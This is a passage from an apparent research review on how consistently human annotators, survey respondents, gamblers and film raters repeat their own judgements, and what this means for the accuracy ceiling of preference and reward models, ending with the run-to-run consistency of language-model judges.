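The 88.4% is the share of texts whose most common label was the same in both rounds. It is higher than the average for individuals because independent changes tend to cancel out. If each of 22 people independently has a 70% chance of calling a text hateful, one person will give the same label twice only 58% of the time, but most of the group will call the text hateful in about 96% of rounds.

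Even so, the majority changed on about 11 of the 96 texts, presumably ones on which the group was almost evenly split. The same people voted in both rounds. If a new group had voted in the second round, differences between the groups would probably have changed more of the results.

A stable majority can still be wrong. In this study, the majority matched the dataset's original labels only 71.7% of the time, although the two original annotators had reported almost perfect agreement with each other. Developers who collect one label per pair of responses also have no majority to rely on, so the figure for individual annotators describes their data better.

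### Four tasks with disputed items

*Consistency is Key* repeated the exercise with four kinds of label. Annotators judged whether texts were offensive and whether their sentiment was positive, negative or objective. They also did two tasks that researchers usually consider more objective. For entailment, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and for anaphora, they decided whether an expression referred to something. Each task had 50 items. Of the 30 people who started, 16 finished both rounds, which were two weeks apart.

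| Task | Possible labels | Self-agreement | Between-annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on an ordinary sample. However, the people who dropped out might have been less careful than those who stayed, which would make the measured consistency too high.

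The overall 74.2% is very close to the 74.5% for hate speech, and the researchers call the results remarkably similar. But the hate speech texts were not selected for disagreement, and two of the four tasks had three possible labels, so the similarity doesn't show that people are naturally about 75% consistent. Fewer labels make chance matches more likely, which may also partly explain why offensive language and anaphora had the highest agreement.

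### How much disagreement comes from wavering

Repeat labels make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. Take one item with two possible labels, and let p be the chance that a particular person picks the first. If that person labels the item twice, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If q is the average of p across everyone, answers from two different people differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of 2p(1 − p) from 2q(1 − q) gives twice the variance of p, which measures how much people's underlying tendencies differ.

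This variance is zero in the wavering pool described earlier and explains all the disagreement in the divided pool. Dividing the flip rate by the rate at which two people differ therefore gives the share of disagreement due to wavering. The same reasoning works for three labels.

| Data | One person changes | Two people differ | Share from wavering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, ranking sentences | 30.9% | 42.2% | 73% |
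| Translation, ranking phrases | 17.5% | 32.9% | 53% |
| Translation, accepting phrases | 7.2% | 17.9% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 25.5% | 35.8% | 71% |
| Offensive language | 25.6% | 31.7% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 30.8% | 36.4% | 85% |
| Entailment | 27.4% | 41.4% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 19.5% | 23.8% | 82% |

These shares are rough estimates that assume the two answers are independent and the repeated items are typical of the rest. If annotators remembered their first answers, the true share is higher. The calculation also counts any shift in their standards between rounds as wavering. The last four rows come from only 16 people.

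Even with these caveats, annotators' inconsistency with themselves could account for a large part of the disagreement in every row. In most of these tasks, people's stable views seem closer together than their single labels suggest, which matters for anyone who reads disagreement between annotators as a sign of different values. The share of disagreement that self-inconsistency could explain is lowest for entailment among the four classification tasks in *Consistency is Key*, although the researchers had expected more stable differences of opinion in the offensive language and sentiment tasks.

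If answers are independent, average self-agreement on a set of items can't be lower than between-annotator agreement, because a variance can't be negative. The 2014 WMT results for German-to-English translation seem to break this rule, with a kappa of 0.344 for self-agreement and 0.368 for agreement between annotators. The most likely explanation is that there were too few repeats, or that the repeated comparisons were harder than the others.

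### Sorting items by their agreement

The researchers behind *Consistency is Key* wanted to use the same two measures to explain why people disagree about a particular item. They proposed a grid with four cells:

| | Low agreement between people | High agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| High self-agreement | Subjective: people hold different, stable views | Straightforward |
| Low self-agreement | Ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled | Systematic errors or a change in values |

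The cells for subjective and ambiguous items correspond to the divided and wavering pools, respectively. The cell for systematic errors should be almost empty, because people who keep changing their answers independently can't reliably agree with each other. Items can still fall there if people's answers change together, as when a public event leads most people to judge a remark more harshly.

To test the grid, two postdoctoral researchers read the items and called each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their descriptions did not match the measured agreement, as they should have if the grid worked. The difference between the three groups was very small and not statistically significant.

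The test was unlikely to succeed because the two experts often disagreed about how to describe the items. Their kappas were 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora, the last barely better than chance. They settled their differences by discussion with a third researcher, but that doesn't guarantee the final descriptions are accurate.

The measurements for each item were also imprecise. With 16 annotators, an item whose true self-agreement is 75% has a standard error of about 11 points, so many items could be put in the wrong cell by chance. The hate speech study had a similar problem, with 22 people per text. Self-agreement and between-annotator agreement had a correlation of 0.62 across texts, but no feature of the texts, such as their length or whether they contained slurs, strongly predicted either one. Averages over a whole dataset are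 less affected by this noise, so they can still show how inconsistent annotators are even when the individual ambiguous items can't be identified.

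## Repeated choices and repeated ratings outside language modelling

Repeat labels show how often people change their answers, but seldom why. People might change an answer because the options are close in value, they weren't paying attention, they made up a preference on the spot, or they really changed their minds. These causes leave different patterns when someone answers the same question several times. Economists, survey researchers and builders of film recommendation systems have studied this behaviour, often with more repeats of each question than the chatbot studies.

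### Choosing between gambles

In an experiment published in 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people small bets that they could accept or refuse. Nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard finished the experiment, which took about four months. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) explains that Mosteller and Nogee made each offer several times and recorded how often the person accepted. They treated someone who accepted a bet half the time as indifferent between accepting and refusing it, and so used changes of answer to measure preferences.

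Later economists used repeats to compare theories of how people weigh risks. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked participants the same 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two occasions. For many participants, the answers didn't establish that the newer, more complicated theories were better than the standard one. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, then tested whether the noise in people's answers would fade with practice. It did for some people and stayed high for others.

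Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, ran two larger repeat tests. In the first, 155 people saw each pair of gambles four times in one session and made the same choice in 80.7% of comparisons between rounds. In the second, 28 people saw each pair 12 times over three days and made the same choice in 76.0% of comparisons. They put the rate in Hey's experiment at 89.8%, but that figure comes only from comparisons of neighbouring rounds.

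Participants had to choose one gamble, so these percentages convert into flip rates of about 19%, 24% and 10%, all lower than the 32% in the three-day chatbot test. Gambles with two or three stated outcomes are presumably easier to compare than two pages of advice, and the chatbot test also counted changes to a tie as flips.

Spicer and colleagues suspected that people might be reacting to the gambles they had just seen, so they showed the pairs in the same order in some rounds and a different order in others. This made no difference to consistency. However, people repeated their choices more often when one gamble had a much higher expected value (its average payout over many plays) than the other. Kingsley, an economist, also found that inconsistent choices became rarer as the difference in value grew.

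### Close in value or hard to compare

These results suggest that people switch when two options are worth about the same to them. The drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, explains how this could happen. A person collects noisy evidence about options A and B and keeps a running total, X:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α × (value of A − value of B) + noise

The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper threshold and B when it reaches a lower one. The constant α sets how quickly a difference in value affects the total. If A is much better, the total climbs steadily and the person nearly always chooses A. If the values are close, the choice depends largely on noise and takes longer.

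Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that this explanation is incomplete. They asked 80 students to choose between lotteries that paid tokens according to the roll of a four-sided die, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. In the first part of the experiment, each question appeared three times in the same form, with other questions in between. The students didn't know that questions would repeat. The table shows five of the ten questions.

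| First lottery | Second lottery | Difference in average payout | Students who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 98, 98, 98 | 103, 103, 103, 103 | 5 | 0% |
| 17, 17, 18, 18 | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 10, 10, 90, 90 | 32, 45, 45, 56 | 5.5 | 45% |
| 38, 38, 38, 77 | 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 39% |
| 13, 30, 51, 81 | 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 51% |

The average payoffs of the lotteries in the second row differ by only half a token (two and a half cents), yet 94% of students gave the same answer all three times. The first lottery never pays less than the second, so students had no trade-off to consider. In the fourth row, the average difference is more than ten times as large, but one lottery is safer and the other offers a better chance of a big prize. Students changed their answers far more often when each option had its own advantage.

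Overall, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one question. This is much higher than the figures from other studies, but each student had many chances to be inconsistent. To get a flip rate for a single question, suppose that a student answers it A, A and B. Two of the three possible comparisons between these answers show a change, and the same is true of any three answers that aren't all alike. The flip rate is therefore two thirds of the share of students who changed their answer. On the four hard questions, an average of 46% changed, which gives a flip rate of about 30%. On the other six, the flip rate was about 1%.

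The same students were therefore about 70% consistent on one set of questions and 99% consistent on another. A preference dataset's flip rate likewise depends on how many of its pairs involve a hard trade-off.

Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated how much each lottery was worth to each student, given the student's attitude to risk. Hard questions still produced many more changes after adjusting for the difference in estimated value. This evidence is weaker, because they estimated attitudes to risk from a single investment task and may have misjudged which lotteries were close for a particular student. They had also picked the hard questions because people in a pilot study were slow to answer them and split almost evenly, so one would expect more changes on them. The 17-token example doesn't depend on the risk estimates or on how they picked the questions, because those two lotteries are close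 for anyone.

Slightly improving one option could distinguish the two explanations. The improvement should settle the choice if someone switches because the options are almost equal in value, but it may not if they switch because the options are hard to compare. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a later experiment in which people chose between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could also ask for a random mix of the two. On average, they wanted a mix whenever the sure amount was between $5.30 and $12, so adding a dollar to the sure amount would leave many of them as undecided as before.

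For chatbot responses, this suggests that similarity alone won't predict which labels are unstable. If two responses are identical except that one has a wrong date, an annotator who notices the mistake should choose the same one every time. An annotator comparing a short, friendly answer with a thorough, dry one could change their choice often, even though the answers are very different.

### Switching on purpose

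In another part of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva told the students that they would ask each question three times in a row. Nobody could have forgotten the previous answer, but 71% of students still changed at least one answer. On the four hard questions, the average flip rate was about 27%, almost as high as when the repeats were far apart.

| Changed answers when repeats were far apart | Changed answers when repeats were in a row | Share of students |
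|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6% |
| Yes | No | 23% |
| Yes | Yes, with no changes on questions where one lottery was never worse | 61% |
| Other patterns | | 10% |

The researchers conclude that most students switched deliberately. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had given different answers in a row said they had meant to, usually to hedge or diversify. The computer paid out on one randomly chosen round, so a student who picked the safe lottery twice and the risky one once was in effect choosing a two-to-one mix of the two.

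Under standard expected utility theory, people have no reason to hedge by choosing a mix of two lotteries. The mix is worth the average of its parts, so it can't be worth more than the better lottery. People who hedge must be evaluating the lotteries in some other way, perhaps because they aren't sure how much they dislike risk and want to avoid a choice that looks bad if that dislike is strong or if it is weak.

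Agranov and Ortoleva's conclusion also depends on ruling out other explanations. They assume that a student's tastes stay fixed across three consecutive repeats, and that the student doesn't gather new evidence about a question they have just answered. If tastes can vary from one click to the next, ordinary noise could produce the same result, and they acknowledge that their data can't rule this out.

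Agranov and Ortoleva also let students pay one token for the computer to flip a coin between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who has a clear preference at that moment and follows expected utility theory would never pay for a coin flip. This is convincing evidence that a sizeable minority switched deliberately. For everyone else who switched, the evidence relies more on what they said afterwards. In a later overview, Agranov and Ortoleva accept that changing preferences and mistakes also contribute to switching.

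An annotator has less reason to hedge, because they don't receive the response they choose and choosing the other one next time doesn't protect them from anything. They may still alternate between two good responses because it seems fair. Showing a few pairs several times in a row would test this with few extra labels. Annotators who change their answers across these immediate repeats are probably expressing doubt about which response is better. If their answers stay the same across the immediate repeats but change after a week, forgetting or a change of mood is more likely.

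### Inattention

Random clicking should affect easy questions as well as hard ones. Suppose that someone guesses on a share g of questions and otherwise picks the obviously better option. They will pick the worse option with probability g/2, so their flip rate on obvious pairs will be

2 × (g/2) × (1 − g/2) = g × (1 − g/2)

A flip rate of about 1% on Agranov and Ortoleva's easier questions therefore corresponds to guessing about 1% of the time. Guessing at that rate would explain only about one percentage point of the 30% flip rate on the hard questions.

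Spicer and colleagues also included pairs in which one gamble was clearly better. In their first experiment, they excluded the 11 of 166 participants who chose the better gamble fewer than 10 times out of 12. The remaining participants still changed their answers in about 19% of comparisons, so inattention bad enough to fail this test can't be the main cause of these changes.

A test with obvious pairs can still miss people who skim. They can see at a glance that 103 tokens are better than 98, but may not make the effort to weigh a trade-off.

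Low effort can make people more consistent. In both experiments by Spicer and colleagues, people repeated their choices more often as they gained experience. In the first experiment, however, they also became less likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value. They moved towards a simpler rule of picking whichever gamble had the smaller chance of the worst outcome. This may reflect a reasonable preference for safety or a way to get through 200 questions faster.

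An annotator who gradually learns to pick the longer response would show the same rise in self-agreement. To catch such shortcuts, developers would need some pairs in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a pair whose longer response contains an obvious mistake.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Some people may have no preference until somebody asks for one. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied surveys in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many answers changed between surveys. On most issues, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

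Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions on some of these issues, while many others answered almost at random. This is the idea behind the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues found in ratings of chatbot greetings. But Achen (1975) argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that vague questions could produce the same pattern even among people with real opinions. Someone with a stable view may read a vague question differently two years later.

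People can also construct a preference from whatever the question draws their attention to. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets, one with the better chance of winning and the other with the larger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often bid more for the other bet when pricing each one separately. The researchers' explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when they set a bid, which favours the bet with the larger prize.

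Repeating a question in the same form might never reveal a preference reversal, which shows up only when the researcher changes the form. Someone could choose the safer of two bets every time, bid more for the riskier one every time, and agree with themselves perfectly in both tasks. If random error were the only cause, changing the form should shift answers in both directions about equally. A large shift in one direction is evidence that the way the question was asked helped create the preference.

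Annotators may focus on different qualities when they score two responses separately than when they see both side by side. This matters when developers convert ratings into preference labels, because an accuracy limit estimated from repeated ratings may be wrong for direct comparisons, even with the same annotators and responses.

### Passing moods and real changes of mind

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the term "occasion noise" for variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. Mood, tiredness and even the weather can cause it. These influences should be temporary, unlike a real change of mind.

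In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked some people for a second guess immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after three weeks. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a delayed one helped about a third as much.

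Part of this gain follows from arithmetic. If the two guesses have errors e₁ and e₂, then

average squared error of the guesses − squared error of their average = (e₁ − e₂)² / 4

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the squared error of the averaged guess is never larger than the average squared error of the two guesses. Suppose the right answer is 30% and someone guesses 40% and then 24%. The squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. The average guess is 32%, with a squared error of 4. The difference is 64, a quarter of the squared gap between the guesses.

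The more interesting finding was that the average beat the first guess, which arithmetic doesn't guarantee. People's second guesses must have contained some information that their first guesses had missed. Averaging can't remove an error that is the same on both occasions, so if someone always overestimates the number of American airports by the same amount, asking them again won't help.

Asking an annotator to make the same choice three times can show whether they have changed their mind for good, which asking twice can't. If the three answers aren't all the same, the possible sequences are AAB, ABB, BBA, BAA, ABA and BAB. In the last two, the annotator returns to their first answer. If the answers vary independently around a fixed tendency, exactly a third of the inconsistent sequences should show such a return, whatever the tendency is. If the annotator made a single lasting change, none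 should. A share well below a third is therefore a sign that standards have drifted.

In both experiments by Spicer and colleagues, people were less consistent when the rounds were further apart. This is weaker evidence of drift because fading memory could also explain it, as in the labelling studies with longer gaps.

Builders of recommender systems, which suggest films or products that someone might like, often have to identify changes in a person's ratings without a second rating of the same item. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues, 2025) describes how some algorithms treat a rating as noise if it doesn't fit the person's history. If someone who usually gives high ratings suddenly gives low ones, such an algorithm may discard or correct the low ratings. But people sometimes develop new tastes or enjoy something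 they didn't expect to, and Hawat and colleagues warn that filters should preserve these ratings. A second rating of the same item would be better evidence of noise than the first rating's distance from the person's usual score.

### The magic barrier

Research on recommender systems also produced an early version of the accuracy ceiling. In *Recommending and Evaluating Choices in a Virtual Community of Use*, Hill and colleagues (1995) found that people rated the same films inconsistently at different times. According to *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), Hill and colleagues argued that no system could predict such ratings perfectly. Later researchers called this limit the magic barrier.

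The usual measure of error for these systems is the root mean square error, or RMSE. Researchers square the difference between each rating and its prediction, average the squares and take the square root. If a person's ratings of a film vary around a mean μ with variance σ², and the system predicts π, then

expected squared error = σ² + (μ − π)²

The system can reduce the second term to zero by predicting the person's mean rating for the film, but it can't reduce the first, which is the variance of that person's ratings of the film. Across many people and films, the lowest achievable RMSE is therefore the square root of the average variance, which researchers can estimate from repeat ratings.

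Suppose that someone rates a film 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 stars on different days. The mean is 4 and the variance is 0.4, so a perfect predictor has an RMSE of about 0.63. Using one of the person's ratings to predict another is less accurate because both ratings vary, which doubles the expected squared error to 0.8 and gives an RMSE of about 0.89. For the same reason, a reward model can match labels more often than annotators match themselves.

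Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate the same films in three rounds and found that their inconsistency produced RMSEs from 0.557 to 0.8156. If 0.557 is the typical difference between two equally noisy ratings, the barrier is that figure divided by the square root of two, or about 0.39.

#### A barrier that moves

Jasberg and Sizov asked 67 people to rate five film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers in between to interfere with their memories. The ratings varied in 213 of the 335 pairings of a person with a trailer. The researchers used these 213 pairings to calculate a barrier of about 0.733 on a five-star scale.

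Leaving out the other 122 cases, in which people were perfectly consistent, makes the barrier too high. Counting them as having zero variance lowers it to about 0.58. The researchers' variance formula makes the barrier too low, because it divides by the number of ratings, which with only five ratings underestimates the variance by about a fifth on average. Correcting for both gives a barrier of about 0.65.

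Their main objection to earlier work is that researchers had treated the barrier as a single number. Even a perfect predictor would get a different RMSE each time people repeated their ratings, because the ratings themselves would change. Jasberg and Sizov estimated the variance of this score from the individual variances and the number of ratings, N:

variance of the barrier ≈ (sum of σ⁴) / (2N × sum of σ²)

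For their 213 combinations, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.055, so a perfect predictor would score between 0.63 and 0.84 about 95% of the time. A system that scored 0.70 might seem to have beaten the barrier of 0.733 when the difference was only due to chance variation in the ratings.

Rankings of good systems are also unreliable. Jasberg and Sizov compared three predictors, one of which always gave each person's mean rating. No system could beat that predictor in the long run, but another predictor scored better in some rounds. As two systems get closer to the barrier, a larger share of their error comes from the ratings, and it becomes harder to tell which is better.

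With more ratings, the luck averages out. Jasberg and Sizov applied their results to the 2.8 million ratings in the test data for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. They estimated a barrier of 0.6687, well below the winning score of 0.8567. They treat the barrier's uncertainty, 0.0007, as a standard deviation in one place and as a variance in another. Their formula suggests that it is closer to a standard deviation, which would make the uncertainty from luck tiny. Their conclusion that the winner hadn't reached the barrier doesn't depend on which reading is right.

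That calculation assumes that Netflix customers rated films as inconsistently as 67 people rated trailers. The contest data couldn't test this assumption because it had no repeat ratings, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The choice of whose inconsistency to measure matters much more than chance on a test set that large, but both can move the barrier enough to change which system appears to win when the test has only a few hundred items.

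## Attempts to make annotators more consistent

The accuracy ceiling depends on who answers and what they are asked, so developers can try to raise it by changing the question, training the annotators or replacing them. Many of these changes raise agreement, but agreement can rise in three ways, and only one involves less noise in people's answers.

A clearer layout might help annotators spot a mistake they used to overlook half the time, so that they answer the same question about the same pairs more consistently. Developers could also raise self-agreement by discarding the close pairs, but this doesn't make the annotators themselves more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, keeping only the strong preferences raises self-agreement by about six points. A third option is to ask a narrower question, such as which response has fewer spelling mistakes. Annotators would probably answer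 that very consistently, but developers would learn little about which response is more helpful.

Most studies of these changes measure only agreement between annotators, which also rises when people adopt the same standard.

### Comparing instead of scoring

In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) had judges for the 2007 WMT contest assess translations in several ways, and repeated 10% of the items to measure the judges' self-agreement.

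| Task | Self-agreement | Between-annotator agreement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score fluency, 1 to 5 | 63.0% | 40.0% | 26 seconds for both scores |
| Score adequacy, 1 to 5 | 57.4% | 38.0% | |
| Fluency scores, converted to comparisons | 69.0% | 52.0% | |
| Adequacy scores, converted to comparisons | 69.6% | 53.8% | |
| Rank whole sentences | 74.9% | 58.2% | 20 seconds |
| Rank phrases | 82.5% | 69.3% | 11 seconds |

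The converted scores are the fairest comparison with ranking, because both have the same three possible results. Annotators agreed with themselves 5 or 6 points more often when they ranked directly than when their scores were converted. This may reflect less noise, but the questions also differed, since a ranking covers overall quality and each score covers only one aspect of it. The gain is also no bigger than the change between contests. Self-agreement on sentence ranking was 69.1% the following year, with much the same task.

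Ranking phrases added almost 8 points more, but it is a narrower task because judges had to ignore the rest of the sentence. The same system won under all four kinds of judgement (fluency, adequacy, sentence ranking and phrase ranking) in only 5 of 14 test conditions, so choosing the most repeatable task could change which system wins.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found a smaller benefit from comparison. They measured only agreement between annotators, using Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic corrects for chance much as kappa does, but also handles more than two annotators and missing labels. The same three professional translators judged each passage in three formats.

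| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choose the better of two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Of these tasks, choosing the better translation is the closest to a preference label, and it barely improved on marking errors separately. The researchers suspect that annotators find it hard to weigh accuracy and style without writing anything down. The researchers had also picked translation systems of similar quality, so many of the choices were presumably close.

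Seeing two translations together helped annotators treat shared errors alike. For Chinese-to-English translations, they marked the same error consistently 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67% of the time when they saw them together. This doesn't test whether annotators repeat their own judgments, because an annotator who can see both copies of an error doesn't have to judge it twice from scratch.

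Asking annotators for less detail can also make them more consistent. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) had annotators mark the location and severity of each error, but not its type, and then give an overall score. Annotators agreed more with themselves and with each other than they did with the full error-marking method, and the work took 32% less time. Some of that improvement probably comes from annotators having fewer decisions to make.

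### Finer scales and ties

A five-point scale sometimes forces people to choose between two numbers when their opinion falls between them. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) tested whether a slider would fix this. Online workers rated the fluency of translations and saw some of them again 40 to 60 items later. Self-agreement was 60.4% on the five-point scale and 59.7% on the slider after the researchers sorted the slider positions into five groups, so the coarse scale was apparently not causing the inconsistency.

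A tie option could have a larger effect, in either direction. Suppose an annotator judges 80 clear pairs and 20 close pairs twice, repeating 95% of their answers on the clear pairs and guessing on the close ones. Without a tie option, they repeat 86% of their answers overall. If they always answer "same" on the close pairs, this rises to 96%. If they answer "same" on those pairs only half the time and otherwise guess a side, they repeat 37.5% of their answers to them, and the overall figure falls to 83.5%. The annotator's ability to tell the responses apart is the same in all three cases. If the developers then discard the ties, the remaining pairs are also easier.

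In *TaP* (2025), people compared 300 pairs of responses with ties allowed, and agreement between them approached 80%. The researchers didn't run the same comparison without ties, so the result doesn't show whether allowing them raised or lowered agreement.

### Dropping annotators and pairs

Graham and colleagues got a much bigger improvement by removing workers who failed a quality check. They added damaged copies of some translations, with two words duplicated in random places. To pass, workers had to score the damaged copies lower than the originals, by significantly more than their own scores differed when they rated identical translations twice. Only 13.1% of the slider workers passed, and removing the rest raised self-agreement from 59.7% to 71.8%.

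This result is partly circular, because workers whose repeated scores were close together were more likely to pass the filter, and the researchers then measured self-agreement on repeated scores. Filtering also changed the mix of languages, keeping more than half of the French and Spanish judgements but only 10% of the English ones and none of the German ones.

After workers were filtered for individual consistency, two different workers agreed 30.3% of the time, up from 29.5%. If the filter had only removed noise, agreement between workers should have improved much more. The researchers suggest that some workers were stricter than others, which the filter doesn't address.

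Dropping pairs that annotators disagree on can make a reward model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a dataset in which several people had compared the same summaries of online posts. Agreement ranged from all 22 people choosing the same summary on one pair to an 11 to 11 split on another. The researchers trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons with high agreement, low agreement, a range of agreement or a random selection. The model trained on the range of agreement was the most accurate on a random set of held-out comparisons.

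The choice of pairs also affected what the models learned. The researchers compared each model's scores with expert ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings are identical.

| Quality rated by experts | Trained on high agreement | Trained on a range |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.35 | 0.54 |

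Each training set was used to train only one model, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that pairs everyone agrees on would teach a model more about obvious faults than subtle ones, such as a summary that leaves out the main point.

### Expertise, rubrics and discussion

Experts can be more consistent than other annotators. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques in the same texts before and after a longer annotation job. The self-agreement alpha was 0.514 for experts and 0.394 for everyone else, and experts also agreed with one another more than the others did. The experts' alpha is still low, but not all of the change in their labels is noise. The researchers point out that annotators who repeated every label perfectly couldn't have learned anything in between.

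Expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement between annotators. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries in which experts agreed with one another less in their first round (a kappa of 0.413) than crowd workers did (0.492). After a second round, the experts' kappa rose to 0.713.

A written rubric can produce a similar rise. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators sorted remarks from supportive conversations into nine categories and revised their codebook after each practice round. The kappa between them fell from 0.496 to 0.426, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667. On the full set of 200 conversations it was 0.639, so most of the improvement lasted, although the annotators also had software suggestions by then.

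In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of annotators labelled posts and discussed their disagreements after each round. Agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. The study didn't measure self-agreement, but if answers are independent, average self-agreement can't be lower than agreement between annotators. On that assumption it was at least 93%, compared with about 74% in the earlier study that repeated hate speech labels. The posts in the last round may have been easier, and raw agreement is high anyway if most posts are harmless. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that training can make annotators more consistent with themselves, at least for a yes-or-no question with a shared definition.

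A rubric for chatbot preferences would have to settle trade-offs in advance. For example, it might tell annotators always to prefer the more accurate response, whatever the tone. An annotator who used to waver between a short, friendly answer and a thorough, dry one would then choose the same one every time. But if users sometimes want the friendly answer, the new labels are more consistent but describe those users less well.

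Asking narrower questions doesn't always increase agreement. When Qiu and colleagues asked how similar two responses were, the alpha between annotators was 0.606 for form, but only 0.329 for meaning and 0.373 for overall similarity. The SummEval experts agreed closely on whether a summary was factually consistent (0.798), but much less on whether it was relevant (0.398).

Discussion can raise agreement between annotators. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, report that researchers on an early summarisation project agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after talking them over. Labels are no longer independent once people have discussed them, though. One person may have changed the other's mind by pointing out a missed mistake, or simply by arguing better.

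### Interfaces, time and pay

Gooding and colleagues tested a new interface for choosing among five summaries. When annotators selected a word, the interface highlighted every occurrence of that word in the article and the summaries. Agreement among the six trained annotators fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46.

The highlighting may not have caused the lower kappa. Annotators picked the best summary in the old interface, but in the new one they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, which is harder. They had also used the old interface for at least six months, and their kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. All six said highlighting was useful, though one never used it. The study also found that how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting it was related to how much they agreed, so these changes may be a sign of close calls.

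Other interfaces show annotators a suggested answer. *Closing the Loop* (2023) gave people explanations written by ChatGPT while they looked for undisclosed advertising on social media, and agreement between annotators rose on every measure. The explanations may have drawn attention to real evidence, or everyone may have followed the same hint. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) measured self-agreement by mixing 50 texts the annotators had already labelled with 100 new ones, without telling them. The three people who received automatic suggestions were about as consistent as the two who didn't.

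None of these studies varied time or pay while keeping the task the same. Gooding and colleagues paid annotators by the day so that they had no reason to rush, but had no comparison group paid by the item. In the 2007 translation contest, annotators were more consistent on the tasks they finished faster, but only because those tasks were simpler.

None of these studies tested the same people on the same pairs of chatbot responses under two conditions and counted how often they changed their minds. The clearest improvements came from asking people to compare items instead of scoring them, and from training people to apply a definition. The studies did not test whether anything can make people more consistent about which of two good responses is better overall without narrowing the question.

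### AI judges

Developers also use language models as annotators because they are faster and cheaper than people. To measure the self-consistency of such models, Haldar and Hockenmaier gave three openly available ones the same items three times each, with identical instructions, and calculated alpha across the runs.

| Judge | Is this summary accurate? | Which chatbot conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
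| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. Because it could also declare a tie, the remaining comparisons had either two matching verdicts or none. Any two runs therefore agreed between 61% and 74% of the time on average, which is no better than people did in the repeat studies of text classification. But the tasks differ, and Haldar and Hockenmaier had no repeat labels from people for the same conversations.

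Language models' answers vary because the models normally choose each word partly at random, which is called sampling. Turning sampling off makes the answers repeatable, but Haldar and Hockenmaier report that it also makes them less accurate. The evidence for this is thin, because accuracy on the summary task fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which for each model is no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Taking the majority answer from three runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

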